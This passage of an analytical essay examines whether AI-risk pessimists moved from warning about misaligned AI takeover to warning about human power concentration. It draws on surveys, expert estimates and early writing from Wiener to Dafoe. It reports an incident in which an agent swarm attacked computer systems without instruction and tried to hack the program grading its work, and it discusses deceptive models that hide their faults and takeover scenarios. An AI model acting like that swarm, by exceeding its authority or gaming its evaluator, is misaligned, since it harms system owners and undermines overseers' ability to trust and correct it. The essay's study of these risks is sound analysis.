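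The essay's other main argument is that engineers will have second chances. Yudkowsky and Soares think they will have only one try, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone must never attempt it. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between weak and all-powerful AI. They say that Microsoft would be difficult to shut down but could not conquer the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them. As an example, they say models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

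How well this works depends on how long the middle range lasts. If a fault takes a year to understand and repair, models make a year's worth of progress in that time at the old pace, and about two years' worth at METR's estimated pace. AI may also speed up the repairs, so engineers won't necessarily fall behind. Barnett and colleagues wrote before there was good evidence of acceleration and didn't address it. Their argument also assumes that people can see the faults, but a deceptive model would hide them.

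Some researchers have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His view is useful evidence because he had earlier conceded publicly that alignment looked easier than he had expected. It is still a prediction, not an observation of an AI trying to take over.

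### What AI researchers think

If the takeover prediction had visibly collapsed, one might expect AI researchers in general to have become less worried. The best evidence on this is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading conferences or journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

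*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the main question for an audience at Harvard, gives its wording. The question asked how likely respondents thought it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity on a similar scale. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered this version. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

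Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it was the fourth round, after those of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Alexander cited this round in defence of the company leaders. Over half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 72 percent wanted more priority for AI safety research. All 1,580 had presented papers at large AI conferences.

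Worry therefore doesn't seem to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, and it may have risen. If Alexander's figure comes from the main question, the median rose from 5 percent to at least 10. If it comes from the version of the question that produced the 51 percent in 2023, the result hardly changed. The two samples were also different groups, and the later answers are now two years old.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, that asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. This may well raise the estimates, but it is less of a problem for comparisons between years if the wording stays the same, because it should affect both rounds alike.

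The main question also doesn't distinguish between harm caused by AI systems themselves and harm caused by people using them, which is a more serious limitation for judging the charge. "Future AI advances" could cause extinction because a misaligned system killed everyone or because a terrorist used an obedient system to design a disease. A permanent dictatorship built on AI might also count as severe disempowerment. A researcher who had moved five percentage points from AI takeover to human misuse would give the same answer as before. The 2023 survey had a separate question about authoritarian control, but it measured how concerned researchers were, not how likely they thought it was. The surveys can show that researchers as a whole had not stopped worrying by 2024, but not that they were still worried about takeover in particular.

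### When each part changed

The second premise of the charge is that takeover predictions had already weakened when the pessimists turned to power concentration. That turn became visible between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

| Part of the prediction | Early 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to superintelligence | Weaker, mostly since before 2020 | Still weak, but a takeoff over a few years is more plausible |
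| One developer far ahead | Weaker | Still weak |
| Alien goals | Much weaker, since about 2023 | Weak, with new doubts about reasoning models |
| Deception and exceeding authority | Some examples, mainly from tests | Considerably stronger |
| Takeover | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The second premise is partly true. Someone who turned to power concentration in early 2025 could have pointed to real evidence that the original takeover story had weakened, especially its claims about goals. But the prediction of a sudden jump had lost support too early to easily explain the move. The two best-known statements of the critics' case, by Sacks and by Barnett and colleagues, can't explain it either, because both appeared after 80,000 Hours had moved power grabs up its list.

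Since then, most of the new evidence has strengthened takeover predictions. Anyone who set takeover aside in 2025 because AI models seemed slow to improve and easy to control had much less reason to do so by the end of 2026.

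## Whether the most pessimistic camps changed their estimates

The people who think AI takeover is most likely have changed their views least. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI still expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Daniel Kokotajlo's team and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also write about what could go wrong if alignment succeeds, but they still treat misaligned AI as the first danger to survive. The critics' best example of a shift is David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to test AI models for misalignment and now mostly studies how people could lose control even if AI is obedient. But he was already worried about that in 2022, and dictators are only a small part of his concern.

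Few of these people have estimated the probability of the same outcome at two different times, so what they argued and when is often better evidence than their estimates.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the title is roughly their thesis. They argue that developers can train an AI to behave in a certain way but can't choose what it ends up wanting. In one of their examples, an AI trained to paint a barn red may not come to care about red barns. It may instead like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted.

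The danger begins when such an AI becomes far more intelligent and finds better ways to get what it likes, most of which don't involve barns. People would then only be in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone using methods that humans could not foresee. They are about as sure that it would succeed as they are that Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, would beat a person.

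If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence, because a careful democracy and a cruel dictator would have much the same training methods and neither would get the AI it wanted. A dictator could still use weaker, obedient AI to spy on people or stage a coup, which their book's main argument doesn't rule out. But if he ordered a superintelligence to secure his rule, they expect it would kill him along with his subjects. This is why they want a worldwide ban and take little interest in which company or country is ahead.

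An AI-enabled dictatorship requires AI that does what the dictator wants, so MIRI could not make it the main worry without giving up the book's central claim. MIRI also puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively, which leaves less than 10 percent for all other outcomes, including dictatorship.

A figure that high also requires every step of the argument to be nearly certain. Suppose there are five steps: someone builds superintelligence, ordinary training fails to align it, better methods fail too, no warning persuades governments to shut it down, and the superintelligence can kill everyone. For the total to exceed 90 percent, each step has to be about 98 percent likely, given the ones before it. At 90 percent each, the total would be only 59 percent. If new evidence cut a single step from 98 to 70 percent, the total would fall to about 65 percent.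 A new worry about dictators could not make up the difference, because the figure covers only extinction and most dictators want people to rule over.

MIRI's staff have not visibly lowered their estimates. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI risks. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team discussed it with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Stewart complained that companies lacked the techniques to steer and control what they were building, and said "the house is on fire". MIRI had made the same objection before anyone accused pessimists of turning to power concentration.

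Critics can still fault this record on other grounds. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize complained that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept no observation as evidence against their views, which amounts to saying that they never change their position. MacAskill thinks the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and has suggested a range of 1 to 40 percent. He worries about what their remedy, a worldwide ban, might do. He wants strategies for reducing takeover risk not to make human coups more likely, and a worldwide ban would need a powerful enforcer.

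### Kokotajlo and the two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. His best-known work, AI 2027, came out in April 2025, just as interest in power concentration was growing. In one of its two endings, a small committee rules the world. A critic could easily take the timing and this ending as a sign that he was changing the subject.

But the story is mostly about misalignment until it splits into separate endings. A reader's comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of Amodei's January essay, traces the decline in alignment through three generations of AI: Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't work against its makers, and Agent-4 does work against them. The committee rules only in the ending where the company fixes the misalignment.

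Someone who thought the takeover story had failed would have had little reason to centre a new scenario on it. The order of events also fits the view that power concentration is a danger in worlds where alignment works. On that view, the concern adds to the older warning about takeover, although Kokotajlo would still have a reason to worry if the news about alignment were good.

The two endings don't show whether his own estimate of the chance of takeover has gone up or down, because a story with two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely. His team has kept the probabilities separate, since its guess about a chief executive becoming dictator assumed no AI takeover. If a team publishes both figures, outsiders can see whether one rises as the other falls.

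### Mowshowitz's two phases

Soon after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment in early 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and divided the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment, defend against catastrophic misuse and avoid related failures. If they fail, they lose. Otherwise they enter Phase 2, in which AI is better than humans at essentially everything and humans still somehow have to keep control of the future.

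Mowshowitz expects humans to lose control in Phase 2 by default, through the competitive pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He thought Tyler Cowen, in responding to their paper, wrongly assumed that every AI would have an owner who controlled it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AIs act on their own, because an owner who insists on approving each step will fall behind.

In his account, the owners eventually lose power too, so he is not describing power concentration in the critics' sense. He also kept the older warning, writing that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically", especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence failed. He said he had been trying to make the Phase 2 argument for some time without much success, so it was probably not a response to the events of 2025.

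The two-phase view does make it harder to catch someone moving the goalposts. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving Phase 1 and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of surviving Phase 2. The chance of surviving both is 5 percent, so the total risk is 95 percent. If very good news about alignment then raises the first chance to 80 percent, the total risk falls only to 92 percent. Phase 1's contribution to that total drops from 50 percentage points to 20, while Phase 2's rises from 45 to 72.

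To an outsider, this person's main reason for pessimism has changed while their total estimate has hardly moved, which is what the critics describe. But the arithmetic is correct, and the total fully reflects the good news. The person has not moved the goalposts if they settled on 10 percent for Phase 2 before the good news arrived. If they settled on it afterwards, they need new evidence about Phase 2 to answer the critics.

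### The warnings of September 2026

The events of September 2026 are hard to explain if technical researchers had quietly stopped worrying about misalignment by 2025. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

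Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon's prediction that the AI companies would soon build superhuman systems able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". This matches the old warning, since the systems themselves acquire the power. Coxon also cared about which humans were deciding. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought private companies should not decide on their own to develop such capabilities.

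Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die".

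On 12 September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for AI development to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work.

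The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

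This was a large change from January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had warned against "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He had also called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he wanted to slow it, and named the evidence that had persuaded him. He did not concede that the 2023 calls for a pause had been right. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

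Amodei's emphasis therefore moved towards misalignment, whereas the charge is that pessimists moved away from it and towards power concentration. The evidence he relied on also moved towards misalignment, since an incident in which agents exceed their instructions doesn't show whether a human would use obedient agents to stage a coup.

One objection is that all these people work for AI companies, or did until that week. Axios reported that many readers saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. But telling investors that the company has no plan for its most serious problem would be a strange way to promote it, and Coxon was leaving the industry.

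A better objection is that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei are not the longtermists who took up power concentration in 2024 and 2025, so their warnings are poor evidence about what those longtermists believe. Someone might also have lost confidence in takeover predictions in early 2025, started worrying about dictatorship instead, and become worried about misalignment again after the incidents of summer 2026. The September warnings are evidence against a general and lasting retreat from those predictions among technical researchers, but they don't rule out that some people retreated for a year.

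The claim that humans are a bigger danger than AI was common that month, but some of the people making it were sceptics. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column for VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He worries much more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Franzen had never been a pessimist about extinction, so he had no failed prediction to replace. Anyone who assumes that such claims come from former doomers could easily mistake a disagreement between different people for a change of mind.

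Franzen also cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September, in which 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions in earlier AI polls. But if the result is roughly right, campaigners by then had less need to talk about dictators to find an audience.

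### Duvenaud

David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. In 2023 and 2024 he led the Anthropic team that evaluates models for misalignment. His profile at MATS, a research training programme, says he now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", which means keeping states and institutions on the side of human interests once AI can do everything people do. In August 2025 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

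Much of his explanation for that figure would apply even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Wiblin asked why humans, who would own the AI systems, wouldn't collect the profits and become richer than ever. Duvenaud compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people. He expected human owners to end up in a similar position, nominally in charge of a vast machine economy that they neither understood nor contributed to.

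This might be pleasant for a long time, but it would become dangerous if land or energy became scarce again. A family living on an acre would then be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might come to see the family as criminally decadent. Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep even a small share forever, but he thought they would be very vulnerable.

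This case fits the critics' charge in outline, but less well in detail. The outline is that a researcher who once tested AI for misalignment now gives an extremely high p(doom) and supports it with a process that doesn't require misalignment.

In February 2022, more than a year before GPT-4 weakened the old argument about alien goals, David Duvenaud already shared the usual fear of AI systems making themselves ever more powerful (Gates 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He also worried that ordinary institutions would run out of control in the same way, and he wondered why AI-safety people didn't talk more about runaway governments. He expected most people to become economically marginal even before AI surpassed human ability. He compared humans who were no longer useful to monkeys today, who can't give a speech that changes what people do with the jungle.

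One answer in that interview does help the critics' case. Gates asked how good a future of economically marginal humans would be in 50 years, and Duvenaud called it "pretty optimistic", since many present jobs are miserable. By 2025 he was describing marginal humans as headed for doom. The two answers are compatible, because in 2025 he still expected a comfortable period before the scarcity. But his tone had darkened, and a critic could reasonably ask what he had learned in between.

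He also still expects a misaligned takeover. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, humanity gets some way into gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment, or a much faster takeover happens. Wiblin had asked him to split his p(doom) between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total, so the share of his 70 to 80 points that depends on gradual disempowerment alone is unknown, though his arguments suggest it is large.

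He said he chose his work because it was neglected. He considered ordinary research on loss of control still "massively underinvested in", and thought research on how to align a whole civilisation was even more so, with the major caveat that it was much harder to make progress on. He could give this reason without having lowered his estimate of the chance of a misaligned takeover.

Finally, he isn't very worried about a dictator. He told Wiblin that he did not "exactly fear some new particular party getting in power", because competition would force any party to disempower its citizens. Wiblin asked what his p(doom) would be if he thought a future full of thriving, intelligent, non-human beings was a good one. He said 5 to 10 percent, which was the chance of a stable ruler, human or not, that mostly gets values wrong. Most of his estimate is therefore about humans being replaced, and it depends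 on his judgment that this would be terrible even if the successors flourished. Only a small part is about something like a permanent dictatorship. In 2022 he had feared a lasting dystopia like North Korea, with or without AI, so he seems to have moved away from the worry that pessimists have supposedly adopted.

His total estimate may not have stayed constant either. The title of an April 2025 Doom Debates episode, *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gives a figure 5 to 15 points higher than the one he gave Wiblin four months later. But it's unclear from the title what the figure covers, and a different definition or mood could explain a gap this small.

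### A forum comment with the causes listed separately

A comment in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment also supports the critics. The commenter put the chance of an outcome "in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40 percent. They put the chance of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, at 20 percent, and the chance of a direct takeover after the developers had taken precautions at about 10 percent. On these figures, the slower and more political dangers are about four times as likely as a takeover through scheming.

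This person ranks takeover second, as the critics would expect of someone who had changed the subject. But the comment gives no earlier figures, so the commenter may always have thought this way. It also combines gradual disempowerment with power concentration, and people who study both don't necessarily consider them similarly likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, guesses that some gradual disempowerment risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. If the commenter's 40 percent is mostly gradual disempowerment, it gives little support to the claim that pessimists have switched from warning about AI rulers to warning about human ones.

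### Whether anyone's total stayed level

These are the estimates that can be traced to the person or organisation that made them:

| Who | Date | Figure | What it covers | Main cause feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2025 | Above 90% | Human extinction, unless governments respond aggressively | Misaligned superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Several, not separated |
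| David Duvenaud | August 2025 | 70–80% | Destruction of almost everything he values by 2100 | Competition that displaces humans, along with failed alignment |
| David Duvenaud, if thriving non-human successors counted as a good outcome | August 2025 | 5–10% | The same | A stable ruler with mostly wrong values |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Misaligned superintelligence |

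The largest gaps between these figures may not be disagreements, because the figures describe very different outcomes. Hubinger could accept Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent without contradicting himself, because his own estimate covered only deaths within ten years. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad who thought human extinction was probably 10 to 20 years away but an irreversible loss of control only 1 to 5. Someone with that view could give a low figure for extinction within a decade and a very high one for disempowerment in the same period.

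Nobody in the table has given the same estimate twice, so there is no proof that any of them kept the same total while changing the cause. Such a change would be hardest to detect in Amodei's figure, because it covers anything that goes badly enough. He could come to fear a completely different catastrophe and still say 25 percent. His later writing suggests that he became more worried about misalignment, in which case his figure should have gone up unless his other worries eased. A change would also be hard to detect in Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. It covers only extinction, but people have repeated it for so long that it is hard to tell which year's evidence it reflects.

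The forum commenter came closest to a usable record by giving one set of figures, roughly divided by cause. A second set from before 2024 would show whether the 40 percent had grown as the takeover estimate shrank.

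## Power concentration in AI-safety writing before 2023

The fifth premise of the charge is that power concentration was not already part of the pessimists' case. By 2002 writers on AI risk were warning that a few people could use AI to rule everyone else, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of something similar half a century earlier. But most of them wrote much less about this danger than about misaligned AI, and several said outright that it mattered less.

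Their reasons matter because a ranking can be conditional. Someone who ranked the danger from human rulers second because a superintelligence would probably kill its owners has good grounds for moving it up if AI turns out to obey. A new concern about human rulers needs more explanation if the person had never thought about them before.

### Wiener and the governing machine

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1954 revision of his popular book on the subject, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he answered a review of his work by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle had imagined a governing machine that would collect facts about markets and public opinion and predict how people would react, which would let the state beat everyone else at politics.

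Wiener thought the real danger of this machine was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use machines like it to increase their control over everyone else. He wasn't afraid that it would seize control by itself, since it would be far too crude. A few pages later he retold the story of the Monkey's Paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Writers on AI still use stories like this to explain misalignment. Wiener therefore worried about both human rulers and misalignment, and he put human rulers first.

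He did so because the machines of his day were too weak to cope with the variety of human life, a weakness that he wrote "saves us so far" from being dominated by them. By his reasoning, people should worry more about the machines themselves as they improve, whereas critics accuse the pessimists of shifting their worry from the machines to power concentration.

Wiener had already raised this concern in 1947, when he wrote that there was only a "very slight hope" that the benefits of his field would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. That year he also refused to send a paper to a researcher working on guided missiles, and said that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

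Still, Wiener died in 1964, decades before the accused pessimists began to write, so his writing shows that the idea is old but not that they held it.

### Bostrom's lists

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* introduced the term "existential risk" and sorted such catastrophes into four groups. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In crunches, humanity survives but never reaches its potential. In shrieks, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow and undesirable part of what was possible. Whimpers are slow declines in which the things people value disappear.

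He described three shrieks. In one, a person whose mind runs on a computer makes themselves ever more intelligent and takes over. In another, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. The third is a case of AI-enabled power concentration. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals could form a repressive world government, and the future might then reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

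Bostrom listed the risks in each group roughly from most to least probable, so he thought the repressive government somewhat less likely than the flawed superintelligence. Misaligned AI also appears fourth among his bangs, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down. But he wrote about 110 words on the repressive government, almost exactly as many as in his two entries on badly programmed superintelligence combined. In the shriek he ranked first, one person's preferences also end up governing everyone, although that person becomes the superintelligence instead of using one.

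In his 2005 note *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom considered concentrated power in general. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought that one would probably form eventually, and that with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever.

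He did not think this was necessarily bad. A singleton could end arms races, and if people set it up in advance, it could stop a state, an elite or an individual from using superintelligence to harm everyone else. The danger was that all of civilisation would depend on it. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton.

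Bostrom's ambivalence complicates the defence. He saw earlier than most people that AI could give permanent power to a few, but he also considered some kinds of centralised power a possible cure. People who now worry about coups put more weight on keeping power divided. The term "singleton" was still in use in 2020, when *Singleton*, a LessWrong reference entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, gave two examples of how one might form: an AI after an intelligence explosion, and a world government equipped with mind control and surveillance.

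### Yudkowsky's ordinary programmers

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky addressed who should control a superintelligence. He proposed that the first one should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and then act on the wishes they would share.

Three of his seven motives for this design concern power: to keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's destiny, to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI, and to keep humankind ultimately in charge. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also invented a character named Dennis who thinks it is only fair that he should own the world.

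To show why programmers should not simply give a superintelligence their own values, Yudkowsky imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda terrorists building one. The terrorists ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they would have to recommend a rule that could correct his errors without assuming he already agreed with them, such as consulting the considered wishes of the whole world. If that is good advice for him, the terrorists should follow it too, and so should Yudkowsky.

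Much of the proposal is therefore an attempt to stop a few people from using AI to impose their will. But when someone asked what would happen if terrorists built an AI, he answered that they would fail like everyone else. They would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as a careless programmer who rewarded an AI for smiles would fill it with tiny smiling faces. He said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who he thought were far more likely to get there first. He counted politics among the "tempting distractions" from saving the species.

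Yudkowsky ranked malicious people low as a risk because he thought almost nobody could make a superintelligence do what they wanted. He was less interested in how to deal with anyone who could. When he asked whether rival AI projects would have anything to fight over, he first set aside the ones "run by Dennises who just want to take over the world". His design would restrain only programmers who agreed to use it.

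Bill Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that Yudkowsky's proposal ignored "pre-singularity politics", the struggle over how to design AI before it becomes superintelligent. He had already made the same objection to an earlier set of guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI. The complaint that AI-safety researchers talk too much about rogue AI and too little about who controls it is thus at least two decades old.

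### Caplan and the problem of succession

The longest early treatment of permanent dictatorship is the economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2005 that they had asked him for a chapter on the subject.

Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted longer. He thought rebellion from below was a minor problem, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country afraid. The regimes softened when a leader died and a less committed successor took over. Officials near the top could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and some of them lost faith. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it fell behind. A single totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials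 would have no better country to look at and no rival could overtake it.

He looked for technologies that could solve the succession problem. He thought better surveillance of the public would make little difference, because the real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans might expose them, genetic screening might prevent their birth, and life extension might keep the original dictator in office indefinitely.

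He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 percent. He also gave figures for particular circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
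| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate of the risk changes by a factor of 250 with the number of countries, and by a factor of about three with control over genetic screening. He therefore feared gradual political union much more than any invention. He warned that exaggerated predictions of doom could lead people to accept a world government, and repeated the warning on Econlib in 2008. He was writing about catastrophes in general, but his warning applies to anyone who wants a global authority to restrain AI.

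Caplan's 2008 chapter mentions artificial intelligence only in a footnote. Bostrom, a leading theorist of AI takeover, had suggested to him that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the secret before the leading country could take advantage of it.

The same volume had a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI risk, which Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) called probably the most important in the book. This is only one reader's opinion, but it fits what happened afterwards. Yudkowsky's subject became a research field in which Caplan's remained a marginal topic for more than a decade.

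### *Superintelligence* and the quarrel over OpenAI

By 2014 Bostrom's emphasis had shifted towards misaligned AI. In the central scenario of *Superintelligence*, the machine decides what happens. Bostrom compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Bostrom asked whether a human group that gained a decisive lead in technology would use it to take over the world, and gave reasons why people might be slower to do so than an AI. One was that they could not trust one another. Suppose 100 people share control, and 60 of them plan to exclude the other 40. Nothing then prevents 35 of the 60 from excluding the other 25, or 20 of those 35 from excluding the other 15. Anyone who joins the first plot may be excluded by a later one, so cautious people may not join.

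Bostrom also discussed developers who might betray their project's sponsors. He thought ordinary precautions such as background checks and independent monitors could address this familiar problem, whereas controlling a superintelligence would need methods nobody had invented. An engineer who secretly makes a model loyal to himself is an example of the familiar problem. In 2014 it looked like a matter for good management, but it is now one of the main scenarios in research on AI-enabled coups.

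A year later, the founders of OpenAI cited concern about concentrated power as one of their main reasons for starting the company. Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no "small set of individuals" could have "AI superpower". Toph's Notes, a reader's summary of a paper by Bostrom on openness, quotes the remark.

Within days, Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that publishing AI research would help reckless developers as much as careful ones. He mocked the idea that a Dr. Evil might "use" a superintelligence as though it were a household appliance. He wrote that if anybody at all controlled the first superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

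Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", first published on Slate Star Codex, contains probably the clearest statement from the period that human rulers mattered less than misaligned AI. Alexander granted that if AI improved gradually, people would have to worry about who controlled it, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. His objection to that approach assumed a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very suddenly. He gave the example of an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun.

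A reader who accepted this argument in 2015 and later saw AI improve gradually should have become more concerned about who controlled it. Alexander published the condition long before anyone had a reason to change the subject. This is good evidence against the charge, and it comes from a writer critics might otherwise cite to support it.

Alexander's "tears of joy" remark is harder to explain away. If a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would once have counted as a victory, then evidence that AI is becoming easier to control is very good news, even if it makes a dictator more likely. Anyone who agreed with Alexander then and now considers such a dictatorship as bad as losing control of AI has changed their mind about how bad dictatorship is, and should say so. But Alexander was partly joking, and a reader could share his view of alignment without agreeing that the dictator would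 be a victory.

Hibbard replied to him as well. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely because an AI needs knowledge as well as computing resources, and must interact with the world to acquire it. He concluded that governments could detect and stop a secret project if the public demanded transparency.

Alexander's view gained support inside OpenAI. In an email that Willison quotes, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote that publishing everything could let "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought the company should become less open as it got closer to success. He took "open" to mean that everyone should share the benefits, which did not require sharing the science. His proposal shows how worries about unsafe AI and concentrated power can conflict. If a company keeps its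 research secret to stop reckless people from copying it, outsiders have to trust the company with the result.

The first principle of OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and the second concerned long-term safety. The charter didn't rank either concern below the other. But it was a promise about the company's own conduct, and it didn't explain how a seizure of power might happen.

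### Governance and lock-in, 2018 to 2022

Allan Dafoe gave a fuller account in his 2018 research agenda on AI governance, which listed "robust totalitarianism" among a few sources of extreme risk, alongside war between great powers, misaligned superintelligence and competition that erodes what people value. He wrote that lie detection, automated persuasion, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders, and that democracies could slide into dictatorship and be unable to get out.

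Some of these technologies would solve the problem Caplan had identified ten years earlier, since reliable lie detection could find the secret sceptics in the party. He had not considered that a ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Dafoe's agenda is the pre-2023 work closest to current writing on AI-enabled power concentration, but it mostly listed questions for other people to answer.

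The following year, Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, the source of two of Clarke and colleagues' scenarios. Neither scenario has any human winners. Christiano compared the early stages to familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest, but in his account the corporations eventually lose control too, so the worry he described was not that a small group would stay in power.

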